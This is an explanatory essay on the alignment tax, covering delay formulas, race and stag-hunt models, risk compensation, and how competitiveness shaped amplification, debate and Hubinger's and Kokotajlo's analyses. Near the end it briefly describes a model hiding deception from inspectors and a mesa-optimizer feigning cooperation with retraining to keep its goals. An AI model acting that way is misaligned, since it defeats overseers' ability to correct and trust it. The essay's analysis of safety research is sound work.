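Suppose an aligned system needs 25% more compute than its unaligned counterpart to perform equally well. A developer can describe this handicap as extra spending, lost performance, or delay. It can pay for the extra compute and get the same performance. If its budget is fixed, it gets only 80% as much useful compute (1/1.25 = 0.8) and loses the performance the other 20% would have provided. Or it can wait until it can afford the extra compute.

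Effective compute makes it possible to calculate the delay. It means the amount of computation a developer can use, adjusted for improvements in algorithms that get more out of each unit. Say this quantity multiplies by g every year, and the aligned system needs 1 + t times as much of it, where t is the tax as a fraction. The developer has to wait until its effective compute has grown by a factor of 1 + t. After d years it has grown by a factor of g to the power d, so

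delay in years = ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a 25% tax costs 0.223/1.386, or 0.16 years, which is about 1.9 months. A system that costs ten times as much (t = 9) is about 20 months late.

| Cost of the aligned system | Delay if g = 2 | Delay if g = 4 | Delay if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 1.7 months | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
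| 25% more | 3.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.2 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Ten times as much | 40 months | 20 months | 12 months |

A given tax delays a developer less when the field moves faster, but rivals also gain more ground in each month of delay. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the tax, so a developer two years ahead could absorb a tenfold tax and still be first. With g = 4, Yudkowsky's two years are equivalent to a sixteenfold tax.

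The conversion assumes that more compute can restore the lost performance. At the maximum tax no amount of compute can, so t is infinite and the aligned system never arrives. The conversion also assumes that the two developers start level and grow at the same rate, and that t stays fixed. Under these assumptions, the careful developer stays 1.9 months behind. If the tax also reduced that developer's profits, and therefore its investment, its g would be lower than its rival's and the gap would keep widening.

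The formula also leaves out work that people have to do in sequence. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, counted this as a separate time-to-deployment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post he wrote soon after the release of ChatGPT. He listed the steps between a raw language model and a finished assistant, which include collecting people's comparisons of answers, training on them and testing the result. These steps had taken about nine months for GPT-3, and he thought his team could by then produce a pretty good model in three by reusing data and code. Most of Yudkowsky's extra time is also sequential work, such as committee work, that sixteen times as much compute would do little to speed up.

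Leike's post also gives a way to measure t. Researchers had usually reported how far a model's scores on standard tests fell after alignment training, but it is hard to convert a three-point drop into a cost. Leike proposed measuring how much extra compute the aligned model needs, while answering, to recover its old score. For example, the model could produce several answers and keep the best. If it always has to produce two to do this, the tax is 100%.

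His next example contains a small error. He puts the tax at 40% if the model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. But the model would have produced one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so the extra compute is three answers on a tenth of the tasks, or 30%. The tax can also be negative. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores, and a negative t in the formula gives the aligned system a head start.

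### What the percentage leaves out

How much a percentage tax matters also depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike gave the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If their compute without any tax came to 1% of the cost of developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax on these systems' performance might be acceptable, since they aren't competing for customers. In the market for language models, where customers can switch suppliers easily, he thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive.

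He also argued that companies would dislike these taxes even without competition, because customers value a worse model less and every day of delay loses sales to people who would have paid for the unaligned version.

A developer doesn't have to spread the cost evenly either. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), Gooen proposes keeping expensive, heavily checked AI agents for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If safety makes 0.1% of a system's actions a hundred times as expensive, the whole system costs about 10% more. With g = 4, that is a delay of less than a month, compared with 40 months if every action cost a hundred times as much. Companies already do something like this when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else send a request.

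The saving depends on knowing which actions are dangerous. Migrating a large company's database is clearly riskier than migrating a small one, and developing a new frontier model is riskier still. But an AI trying to cause harm could look for a route through tasks nobody had marked as critical, which the cheap agents would be handling.

The tax may also change as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) measures it as the ratio of total safety spending to total capabilities spending needed at each level of capability. Some problems are cheap to handle once someone has found a solution. For example, fire-resistant materials also work in much taller buildings than the ones they were first intended for. Computer security requires continued spending because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture, with high spending while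 people look for a solution and low spending afterward.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak somewhere in the middle of the technology's development, since weak systems need little safety work and mature technology leaves little to discover. The world should manage fairly easily if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but developers will need very serious coordination if safety ever needs a thousand times as much investment as capabilities. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one, while a short one may be easier to tolerate. In a follow-up, he guessed that the peak for AI would come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Its height would depend partly on whether AI automates safety research before or after capabilities research, so developers could raise or lower the tax by what they choose to automate first.

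This ratio can't simply replace t in the delay formula, because it counts money spent on research and on applying the results, whereas t is the extra compute one system needs to match another. Someone could spend heavily to find a method that takes almost no extra compute to use.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's 2019 talk placed the tax within a larger tree of problems, which he shared in the post *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The tree starts with making AI go well, which divides into making AI systems competent, making them intent-aligned, and coping with their effects on the world. The tax belongs to the alignment branch, which then divides into paying the tax and reducing it.

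EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry describes two ways to get developers to accept the alignment tax, which are persuading them individually and helping groups of them coordinate. Persuasion may be enough for a developer with no close rivals. Even then it isn't easy, because developers see the cost of precautions in advance and learn their value only later, if at all. A developer that would lose its market by being careful needs coordination, or some other protection from less careful competitors.

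Researchers can also reduce the tax by speeding up work on kinds of AI that are easier to align, or by finding aligned versions of the algorithms that developers already use. Christiano illustrated the first approach with a choice between systems whose beliefs about the world people can read and black boxes optimised by training. Someone who thinks the readable kind is easier to align can lower the tax by making it work better. He associated this approach with MIRI, which thought some kinds of AI looked hard to align. This puts MIRI's theoretical research on the reducing side of the tree, even though its strategy relied on a project with enough of a lead to accept the tax.

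Prosaic alignment belongs with the work on existing algorithms, where Christiano spent most of his time. He was thinking mostly about learning algorithms rather than planning or deduction. In the talk, he then divided the problem into outer alignment (choosing a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want) and inner alignment (making sure the trained system pursues that objective).

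In this tree, persuading companies and negotiating agreements are jobs for governance researchers, while reducing the alignment tax on an algorithm is a job for people who train models. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, observed that policy work appears in the tree twice, once to help the world pay the tax and once to help it cope with AI's effects. Better coordination could often serve both purposes. His example was OpenAI's language model GPT-2, where worries about publication gave researchers time to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and prompted discussion about when not to release a model.

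Dividing the work like this was sensible, because someone who is good at training neural networks may have little to offer a treaty negotiation and can work on reducing the cost without predicting what governments will do. But the two jobs depend on each other. LessWrong's entry defines the technical goal as a cost low enough that developers would be willing to pay it, and how low that is depends on how well the governance work goes. If companies agreed to accept a year's delay, researchers could aim for a fourfold cost (at g = 4), but with no agreement and rivals a month behind, they would have to aim for an increase of about 12%.

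Technical researchers couldn't know which of these worlds they would get, so they had good reason to aim for a low tax. Christiano said that iterated distillation and amplification, his proposal for training an AI with help from copies of itself, aimed for an overhead of about 10%, though he didn't know whether that was possible. With a target like this, technical researchers could work on competitiveness by trying to reduce the overhead, without studying the competitors. Dealings among AI systems fell under coping with impacts, a separate part of the tree from the one that covered the tax.

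## When a developer in a race will pay the tax

A low tax protects people only if developers pay it. Christiano feared that a few defectors could overtake a careful majority, so the case to examine is a developer that expects its rivals to use a safe method and must decide whether to use it too.

### The largest tax that rivals will pay

Suppose n evenly matched developers compete for a prize worth 1 to the winner and nothing to anyone else. If they all pay the tax, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A developer that skips a tax of t raises its chance by kt, where k measures how much a head start helps. But if it wins with an unsafe system, a disaster destroys the prize with probability d.

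A developer that pays along with everyone else expects to get 1/n. One that skips the tax while the others pay expects (1 − d)(1/n + kt). Paying is at least as good when

kt ≤ d / (n(1 − d))

If k = 1, skipping a 10% tax adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning. If d is 20%, two developers will both pay a tax of up to 12.5%, but five will pay only up to 5%. If the five believe that d is 5%, the limit drops to about 1%. Extra rivals lower the limit because a developer with a smaller chance of winning has less to lose by skipping the tax, while skipping it adds as much to that chance as before.

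So far, the developer loses only the prize in a disaster. If the developer also counts other harm from the disaster as L times as bad as losing the prize, d in the formula becomes (1 + L)d. With L = 1 and d = 20%, the limit for two developers rises from 12.5% to 33%.

| Believed chance of disaster | Limit for 2 developers | Limit for 5 developers | Limit for 2, if L = 1 | Limit for 5, if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
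| 5% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 5% | 33% | 13% |

When d is small, the limit is close to d/n, so persuading developers that the danger is twice as great helps about as much as halving the tax. Each developer acts on its own estimate of d, so the least worried developer determines the largest tax that all of them will pay. If four developers out of five put the danger at 20% and the fifth puts it at 5%, the fifth will skip a 3% tax that the other four would have paid.

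If (1 + L)d reaches 1, an unsafe win is worth nothing on average, and no tax is too high. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same cutoff by comparing building superintelligence with not building it. Someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should hold back once the chance of disaster passes 10%, provided the other side does too. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both publicly put that chance at 10% or more.

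The value of k is harder to estimate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race in which each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, skipping a 25% tax gains 1.9 months, which would raise a company's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to only about 54%. Two companies that put the danger at 20% would then accept a tax of about 120%, and five that put it at 5% would accept about 10%, the overhead Christiano was aiming for. But Gan chose the value of a month, rather than measuring it, so that three racing companies in the model would put half their compute into capability research. If a month's lead counted ten times as much, the two companies that put the danger at 20% would accept a tax of only about 8%.

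### If the others are going to skip

These limits assume that everyone else is paying. Suppose five developers face a 10% tax with k = 1, d = 20% and L = 1, and a disaster harms all of them, whoever causes it. If they all pay, each expects 0.2, and a lone defector would expect only 0.18. If they all skip, each wins safely 16% of the time and suffers a disaster 20% of the time, so each expects −0.04. Yet none of them can do better by changing course alone. A developer that went back to paying would expect −0.08, because it would win less often while the other four still created most of the danger. One that quit the race would expect −0.2.

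The developers therefore have two stable outcomes, and they all prefer the one in which everybody pays the tax. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Developers in a stag hunt need assurance more than punishment, because a developer that is confident the others will pay has no reason to defect.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of firms in the race is above a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect it to leave them worse off. In the example above, that number is four. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

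*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further. In its model, a catastrophe that everyone shares cancels out when a competitor compares racing with waiting, so even an enormous one deters nobody. This is right if a competitor's own caution wouldn't make the catastrophe less likely. If its caution does lower the risk, as in the example above, the catastrophe still gives it some reason to wait.

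*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that help developers cooperate, and the example contains a version of each. High trust means that developers expect the others to pay the tax. Low advantage means that a defector gains little, as when kt is small. Low exposure means that a developer loses little by paying when others don't. Shared upside makes it more attractive for everyone to pay, and shared downside makes it less attractive for everyone to skip. Askell and her colleagues suggest correcting people who underestimate the dangers or overestimate how much their interests conflict. This would raise the tax that developers tolerate without any change in the technology.

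It is less clear whether one developer can start the process. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's main scenario, if one of three companies slows down a little, the others keep their speed, and if it slows down a lot, they only partly match it. In the example above, a developer that pays the tax alone gets no reward.

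In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. The firms can race permanently at full speed or "pace", advancing no faster than safety research. Of these two outcomes, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. The firms can hold each other to pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. This is harder if they hide new models until deployment, because a cheater can then build a bigger lead before the other notices.

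If skipping the tax makes victory almost certain, developers must think the risk of skipping it is very high before they will all pay. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game. If no setback occurs, a player who is always unsafe earns 121.6 against one who is always safe, while two safe players earn 59 each. It is stable for both players to be safe only if the risk of a setback is at least 51.5%, and it remains stable for both to be unsafe up to a risk of 92%. The setback hits only the player who took the risk, so the game has no shared disaster.

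### Rivals, hostility and secrecy

In these examples a developer either pays the whole tax or skips it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose any level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

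If nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/μ in its chance of winning. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is a slightly greater chance of ruining a race it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ / (en)

and teams choose full safety only if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity would make two teams perfectly safe.

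*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries, also makes the outcome depend on how bad it is to lose. The paper assumes that a country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. If the countries are evenly matched and racing alone would raise one's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, then under the model's rules each does better to keep to a moratorium as long as the loser gets at least 55% of what the winner gets. Rivals that promised to share the benefits of AI could therefore each find it worthwhile to pay a higher tax.

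Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but when capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, it can lower the risk by making a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

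Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model includes "decisiveness", which measures how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning and plays the same role as k. When decisiveness is low, states choose nearly full safety, because cutting corners gains them little. They also found that sharing information about capabilities reduces the risk unless the race is highly decisive. Sharing lets a state that is far behind see that it can't win, but it also shows close rivals how close they are.

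They use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm secrecy can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the U.S. Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built more missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental ones and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. This is better evidence that uncertainty makes states hurry than that it makes them skimp on safety, and the American build-up could have other explanations.

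AI companies publish some test results and keep some models private, so neither extreme describes them well. The lesson about decisiveness is probably more useful for understanding the tax. A 10% overhead could be harmless while the lead changes every few months, but ruinous if developers come to believe that the next system will settle the race.

### When better safety research leads to more risk

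A developer may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, as a driver might go faster after putting on a seat belt. Economists call this risk compensation. Because of it, a safety method with a lower alignment tax may not make everyone safer, though researchers usually hope it will.

In the simple model, a free safety technique can increase the danger. Suppose two developers face an 8% tax, with k = 1 and L = 0, and believe that an untaxed system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. They pay, because the highest tax they will accept is 12.5%. Then somebody finds a free technique that cuts the danger of the untaxed system to 5%. The limit falls to 2.6%, so both developers stop paying for the safer system, and the danger rises from zero to 5%.

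Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* starts from a similar puzzle, in which everyone learns how to align AI cheaply, yet the systems companies deploy a few years later are as risky as before. The app implements a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety for performance. A breakthrough lets them build equally capable systems more safely, or more capable systems at the old level of risk. In the model, competition can push them to use the whole gain for capability. Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk is unlikely to rise above its earlier level in practice, because that requires restrictive assumptions. Total risk rises in the last paragraph's example only because developers must choose between full safety and none.

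Gan estimates how much of the gain from better safety research is lost when companies race faster in response. In his scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed. Instead they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the safety gain. He took the 75% starting point from another group's scenario, so the levels shouldn't carry much weight, but most of the safety gain remains in each case.

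Companies can trade a safety improvement for more capability only if safety concerns were holding them back. If a company is already building the most capable system it can, the improvement just reduces the risk. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that small improvements may help most when companies care little about safety. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI developers were showing any "meaningful restraint" and thought they might never do so. The post itself suggests a possible case of restraint. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones than they otherwise would. This is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing what those companies would have released without the technique.

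Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research has the opposite effect. In their model, a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth when safety advances quickly, so firms can sustain that pace more easily. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, firms race only when the hazard is below 0.5. If safety advances at nine-tenths of that speed, they race only when the hazard is below 0.1. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other and avoid the danger entirely by staying level with safety, whereas Gan's companies each choose a speed once and always carry some risk. Developers that can observe one another and slow down together therefore stand to gain more from safety research than developers that can't.

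### Making compute cheaper or dearer

A government or chip supplier could also try to change how much of the tax developers pay. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. They take the term "safety tax" from Christiano's talk and represent it by a number, θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

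c^(α − θβ)

where α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with compute. When α and β are equal, doubling both budgets makes the system safer if θ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. Dearer compute therefore improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β. Nobody knows which side of that line advanced AI is on, so the case for restricting compute on these grounds depends on a quantity that researchers have yet to measure.

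In the model, a small subsidy to a careful company can also make things worse, because its unsubsidised rival may cut corners to keep up. A large enough subsidy to one company makes everyone safer, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. It is sometimes better to subsidise the company that worries less about disaster, since the careful one will sacrifice less safety in response. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameter values rather than by proving them, and they assumed that the prize for winning is fixed. If a faster system were valuable in itself, a company with no serious rivals would still have some reason to skimp on safety.

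### Whether rivals would copy the first aligned system

All these models let each developer choose its own level of safety. Real developers copy one another, and some people think this makes defection much less likely. Once one organisation has built an advanced system that works, its competitors will probably build theirs in nearly the same way, because they too will want a system that does what they ask, and repeating a method that has worked is the easiest and least risky way to get one. On this view, a mixture of aligned and unaligned systems is unlikely, because competitors would copy the first design whether or not it was aligned.

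Copying also lowers the tax, because later developers only have to apply a method that the first developer had to discover. If the remaining tax is below the limit, they will adopt the method without a treaty.

But a copier can leave out whatever does not help performance. It would keep training that makes a model follow instructions, because customers want that. It would have less reason to keep a second model that checks every action for signs of sabotage, or a three-month delay for testing, because customers may never notice their absence. The objection is strongest where alignment is part of what makes the system useful, but the tax may already be close to zero in those cases.

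Even faithful copying doesn't guarantee a calmer race. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that when being first brings an advantage, firms with more similar technologies are more likely to deploy too early. Some may instead wait and let a rival discover the dangers. Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its capability research immediately, so nobody can get ahead and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication is late and incomplete, so the leader keeps part of its head start, and a copier still has a reason to drop a safety method that slows it down.

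## How the requirement ruled research proposals in or out

Christiano looked for safety methods that a company would gain little by dropping if it copied an aligned system. In *Prize for probable problems*, a post inviting criticism of his research, he wrote that the long-term goal should be to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned analogue that works nearly as well.

He began with two forms of reinforcement learning. One learns by trial and error without a model of its surroundings, and the other plans ahead, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero does. He thought these were the most likely routes to powerful systems in the short term and particularly hard to align, and he expected methods that worked on them to work elsewhere too. He wasn't yet trying to compete with other kinds of AI.

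In a discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano said he wanted a recipe for turning whatever an AI research programme had produced, such as its hardware, network designs and training algorithms, into an aligned system that could compete with the programme's own. Ideally, the extra work would grow more slowly than the programme. If it grew with the square root of the programme's size, for example, a programme a hundred times larger would need only ten times as much alignment work, and a 10% tax would fall to 1%. Christiano suspected that some programmes had no such recipe and thought that people should treat those with care.

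Competition affected the choice of topic here. An adviser to the world's only AI developer could tell it to use whichever technique was easiest to align, but Christiano had to work on techniques that other people were going to use. It is less clear that competition also shaped the methods he and others then invented, because even a developer without competitors would prefer methods that need fewer resources.

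### Amplification and the step that makes it fast

Some tasks are too hard for a person to judge directly. Nobody can tell straight away whether an economic policy proposed by an AI is good, and training the AI on a substitute, such as how satisfied people say they are, may teach it to manipulate them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification as a way to train AI on such tasks. A person who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, puts those to several copies of the AI, and combines the replies into an answer. The AI then learns to predict the answers this group would give. As the AI improves, so do its copies, and the group can answer harder questions for the AI to learn from.

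At first the AI answers at random, and the group is no better than the person alone. Then the AI learns to copy the person's unaided answers to simple questions. The person can then delegate those questions and answer slightly harder ones. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, so the person has to do this for only a small part of the training data.

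The AI takes little compute to run because it is trained to give the group's answer directly, a step researchers call distillation. If each question splits into five and the splitting goes ten levels deep, a full answer takes nearly ten million replies at the bottom level alone, while the distilled model answers once. According to Christiano and colleagues, it approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person, and the developers can discard the hierarchy of questions after training.

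"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers, using five small puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program took the person's place and split each question into smaller ones. Amplification learned all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, although it needed about twice as much computation per question because copies of the model had to work together to produce each training answer. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

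Doubling the computation for training would delay a developer by six months if effective compute grows fourfold a year, but this delay doesn't measure the alignment tax. Nobody has the correct answers for real tasks of this kind, so a careless rival would train on something like user satisfaction, and the experiment didn't compare against that. The puzzles also couldn't show whether people can break messy real questions into parts, as the three researchers pointed out.

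They wanted a method like this to let AI learn tasks that people can't demonstrate or judge, and to help developers specify complicated goals properly. A developer with no rivals would care about both, and would also insist on distillation to avoid paying for ten million replies to get one answer.

A lone developer might stop distilling earlier, though. The distilled model can solve a task in a completely different way from the person who split it up. Christiano and his co-authors thought this flexibility important because working on separate pieces can be much less efficient than working on the whole problem. But it also means that people lose a record they could have checked. A developer in no hurry could have the model put five subquestions to copies of itself every time, and let people read the replies, using about six times the compute of a direct answer. Christiano was aiming for an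 overhead of about 10%, which rules that out. So competition explains how far the distillation goes better than it explains why the step exists.

Some critics doubted that even the distilled system could compete. One thought it implausible that a distillation step safe enough to trust would produce a system that matched those of developers who accepted no safety restrictions, and concluded that amplification would probably need help from governance. Another objection was that a rival could also use amplification but break tasks into larger pieces, which would be less safe but might work better.

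Researchers still use distillation to remove the running cost of oversight. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers without having to solve the problems itself. A frozen copy of the strong model sees the criticism, and the version in training learns to behave like that copy without seeing the criticism. The developer then needs no critic when people use the model. Any company would like to avoid running two models for every question, so this saving is weak evidence of rivalry.

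### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which argued better. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest side would tend to win even when the judge could not have found the answer alone. In amplification, independent copies of the AI answer the subquestions, whereas in debate the debaters answer them while each defends its own answer to the original question.

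The arrangement saves the judge's time. An argument that branches five ways at each of ten levels has nearly ten million end points, but the debaters pick one disputed point at each level, so the judge has to follow only ten steps. Irving and his co-authors tested the idea using an image classifier as the judge, which could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

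A developer with no competitors would want this saving too, because its staff would be as slow as anyone else's and it couldn't train on hard questions at all without something like it. Running two debaters and a judge for every customer would be expensive, but a developer can hold the debates during training and let a single model answer afterwards. As with amplification, a company under less competitive pressure might prefer to keep the debates after training, which would give its customers both sides of the argument.

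Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and others at DeepMind described in 2018, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict people's judgements and the AI trains on those predictions. When people can't judge a task unaided, they get help from assistants trained in the same way on easier tasks. To assess a novel written by an AI, for example, someone might ask one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the dialogue.

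Leike and his co-authors wanted a solution to the alignment problem to be economical, so that there would be no incentive to create unaligned agents. An aligned agent should cost no more to train, and perform no worse, than agents trained in other ways. This is almost the same as the competitiveness requirement, though the proposal came from a different laboratory.

It is harder to find a part of reward modelling itself that the competitiveness requirement changed. Replacing most human judgements with a model's predictions saves money for any developer, and the approach became popular because it makes assistants more useful. Its low cost seems to have been a reason to choose it over other safety methods, but a developer without competitors might have chosen it anyway.

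### Competitiveness as a grading criterion

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on four criteria. Two were outer alignment, whether the training objective is a good one, and inner alignment, whether the trained system pursues that objective. The other two were training competitiveness and performance competitiveness, a distinction that Hubinger introduced.

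A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing its lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger thought it was easy to concentrate on alignment and neglect these questions. He wrote that doing nothing is quite safe but "doesn't actually help in any way" compared with what would have happened by default.

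One of the proposals Hubinger assessed combines amplification with regular inspections. Whenever the training target changes, a person with access to an earlier version of the model examines the new one for deception. The person can look inside the network with tools and try to provoke bad behaviour.

| Criterion | Assessment of amplification with regular inspections |
|---|---|
| Outer alignment | With unlimited training, the model would imitate a huge tree of people consulting one another. Its alignment depends on who those people are and what they do. |
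| Inner alignment | The inspector must catch deception as soon as it begins, because a deceptive model may learn to hide it. |
| Training competitiveness | Probably good for tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. It could fail if models rarely pass the inspection. |
| Performance competitiveness | Good if people can always break hard tasks into easier ones. It could fail if some tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. |

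Hubinger did not definitively rule proposals out, because his assessment of each one depended on something nobody knew in 2020. But his criteria exposed weaknesses that an assessment of safety alone would have missed. For example, "STEM AI" would train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learned enough about people to deceive them. Hubinger called performance competitiveness perhaps one of its biggest sticking points, because so much valuable work involves people, though he allowed that cures for major illnesses might make up for this.

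"Microscope AI" had a similar difficulty. Developers would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and leave the decisions to humans. That could work well for a chief executive who makes a few important decisions, but not for a business that needs thousands of small ones and can't afford to hire people to make them. Hubinger considered performance its biggest uncertainty.

For amplification, keeping training costs low can also interfere with safety. The inspector is always at least as strong as the system the model learns to imitate, but the model may find a more compact way to do what that system does and become stronger than it. Hubinger wrote that this compression is necessary for training competitiveness. It also weakens the guarantee that the inspector will be stronger than the model.

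Safety and competitiveness don't always conflict. Hubinger wanted inspectors to check that a model was "myopic", meaning it chooses each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's later consequences. A model that took those consequences into account might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict. Ruling out this behavior could make the model more useful as well as safer.

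Of Hubinger's two criteria, only training competitiveness depends on having rivals. A team can't throw away a lead unless somebody is behind it, but a developer with no competitors would still want a system that does useful work, which is what performance competitiveness required in 2020. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, changed the performance criterion to reject a proposal if other AI systems that might exist in the world would easily outcompete the finished model. A system that met every practical need but was much worse than a rival's would pass under the 2020 wording and fail under the 2023 wording.

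### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Kokotajlo thought the requirement might force careful developers to build something dangerous on purpose. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, he assumed that the best AI will come from the best algorithms, trained on the best objectives in the best environments, and that a system lacking any of these will be much less competitive. But a safety scheme such as debate replaces the objective and the environment with its own.

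He imagined that the best route to general intelligence was to evolve a population of huge neural networks in a varied collection of video games. In his scenario, this produces systems about as clever as dogs one year, chimpanzees two years later, and a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that. Developers who want to use debate can train a network from scratch to win debates, but it will probably be much worse at finding the truth than a system that learned from the games first. Or they can train on the games and then retrain the result to debate.

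The second option is competitive, but the games may produce a misaligned mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals other than those its developers wanted. If such a system understood what the retraining was for, it could pretend to cooperate and keep its goals. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive schemes would have to create misaligned systems deliberately and then find a way to align them. He had previously thought of mesa-optimizers as possible accidents.

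A developer without rivals could escape the dilemma by taking the first option and accepting a weaker system. Kokotajlo made a similar point when he wrote that uncompetitive schemes could still be useful if lobbying kept the unsafe alternatives off the market. In his argument, competition changes which risks a careful developer has to take, as well as how much money it can spend.

Hubinger replied that schemes such as amplification and debate depended on a usually unstated assumption that training a model on language alone would be enough to compete. He thought this was probably true. He argued that language contains enough structure to teach high-level thinking, and that people won't much mind if the system is bad at controlling a robot's fingers. If the main purpose of the first highly advanced system is to help build the second, a system that answers questions well may be all that anyone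 needs.

Christiano doubted that predicting text or imitating people would be enough, but he didn't think the schemes had to rely on it. A developer could train an agent that acts in the world together with a question-answerer that "knows everything the agent knows", so that each step of training improved both. He thought a question-answerer added afterwards couldn't learn from the patterns in the agent's main training. It would therefore be less intelligent than the agent and make a poor supervisor.

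Kokotajlo asked whether this would be competitive, and whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano split the problem into two questions: whether a network that does both could be only slightly larger than one that just plays, and whether training could find it in only slightly more time. He thought the answer to both was probably yes, since the question-answerer only has to report information the system already has. Either answer could turn out to be wrong, and Kokotajlo was pleased to have predictions that researchers could test before it was too late.

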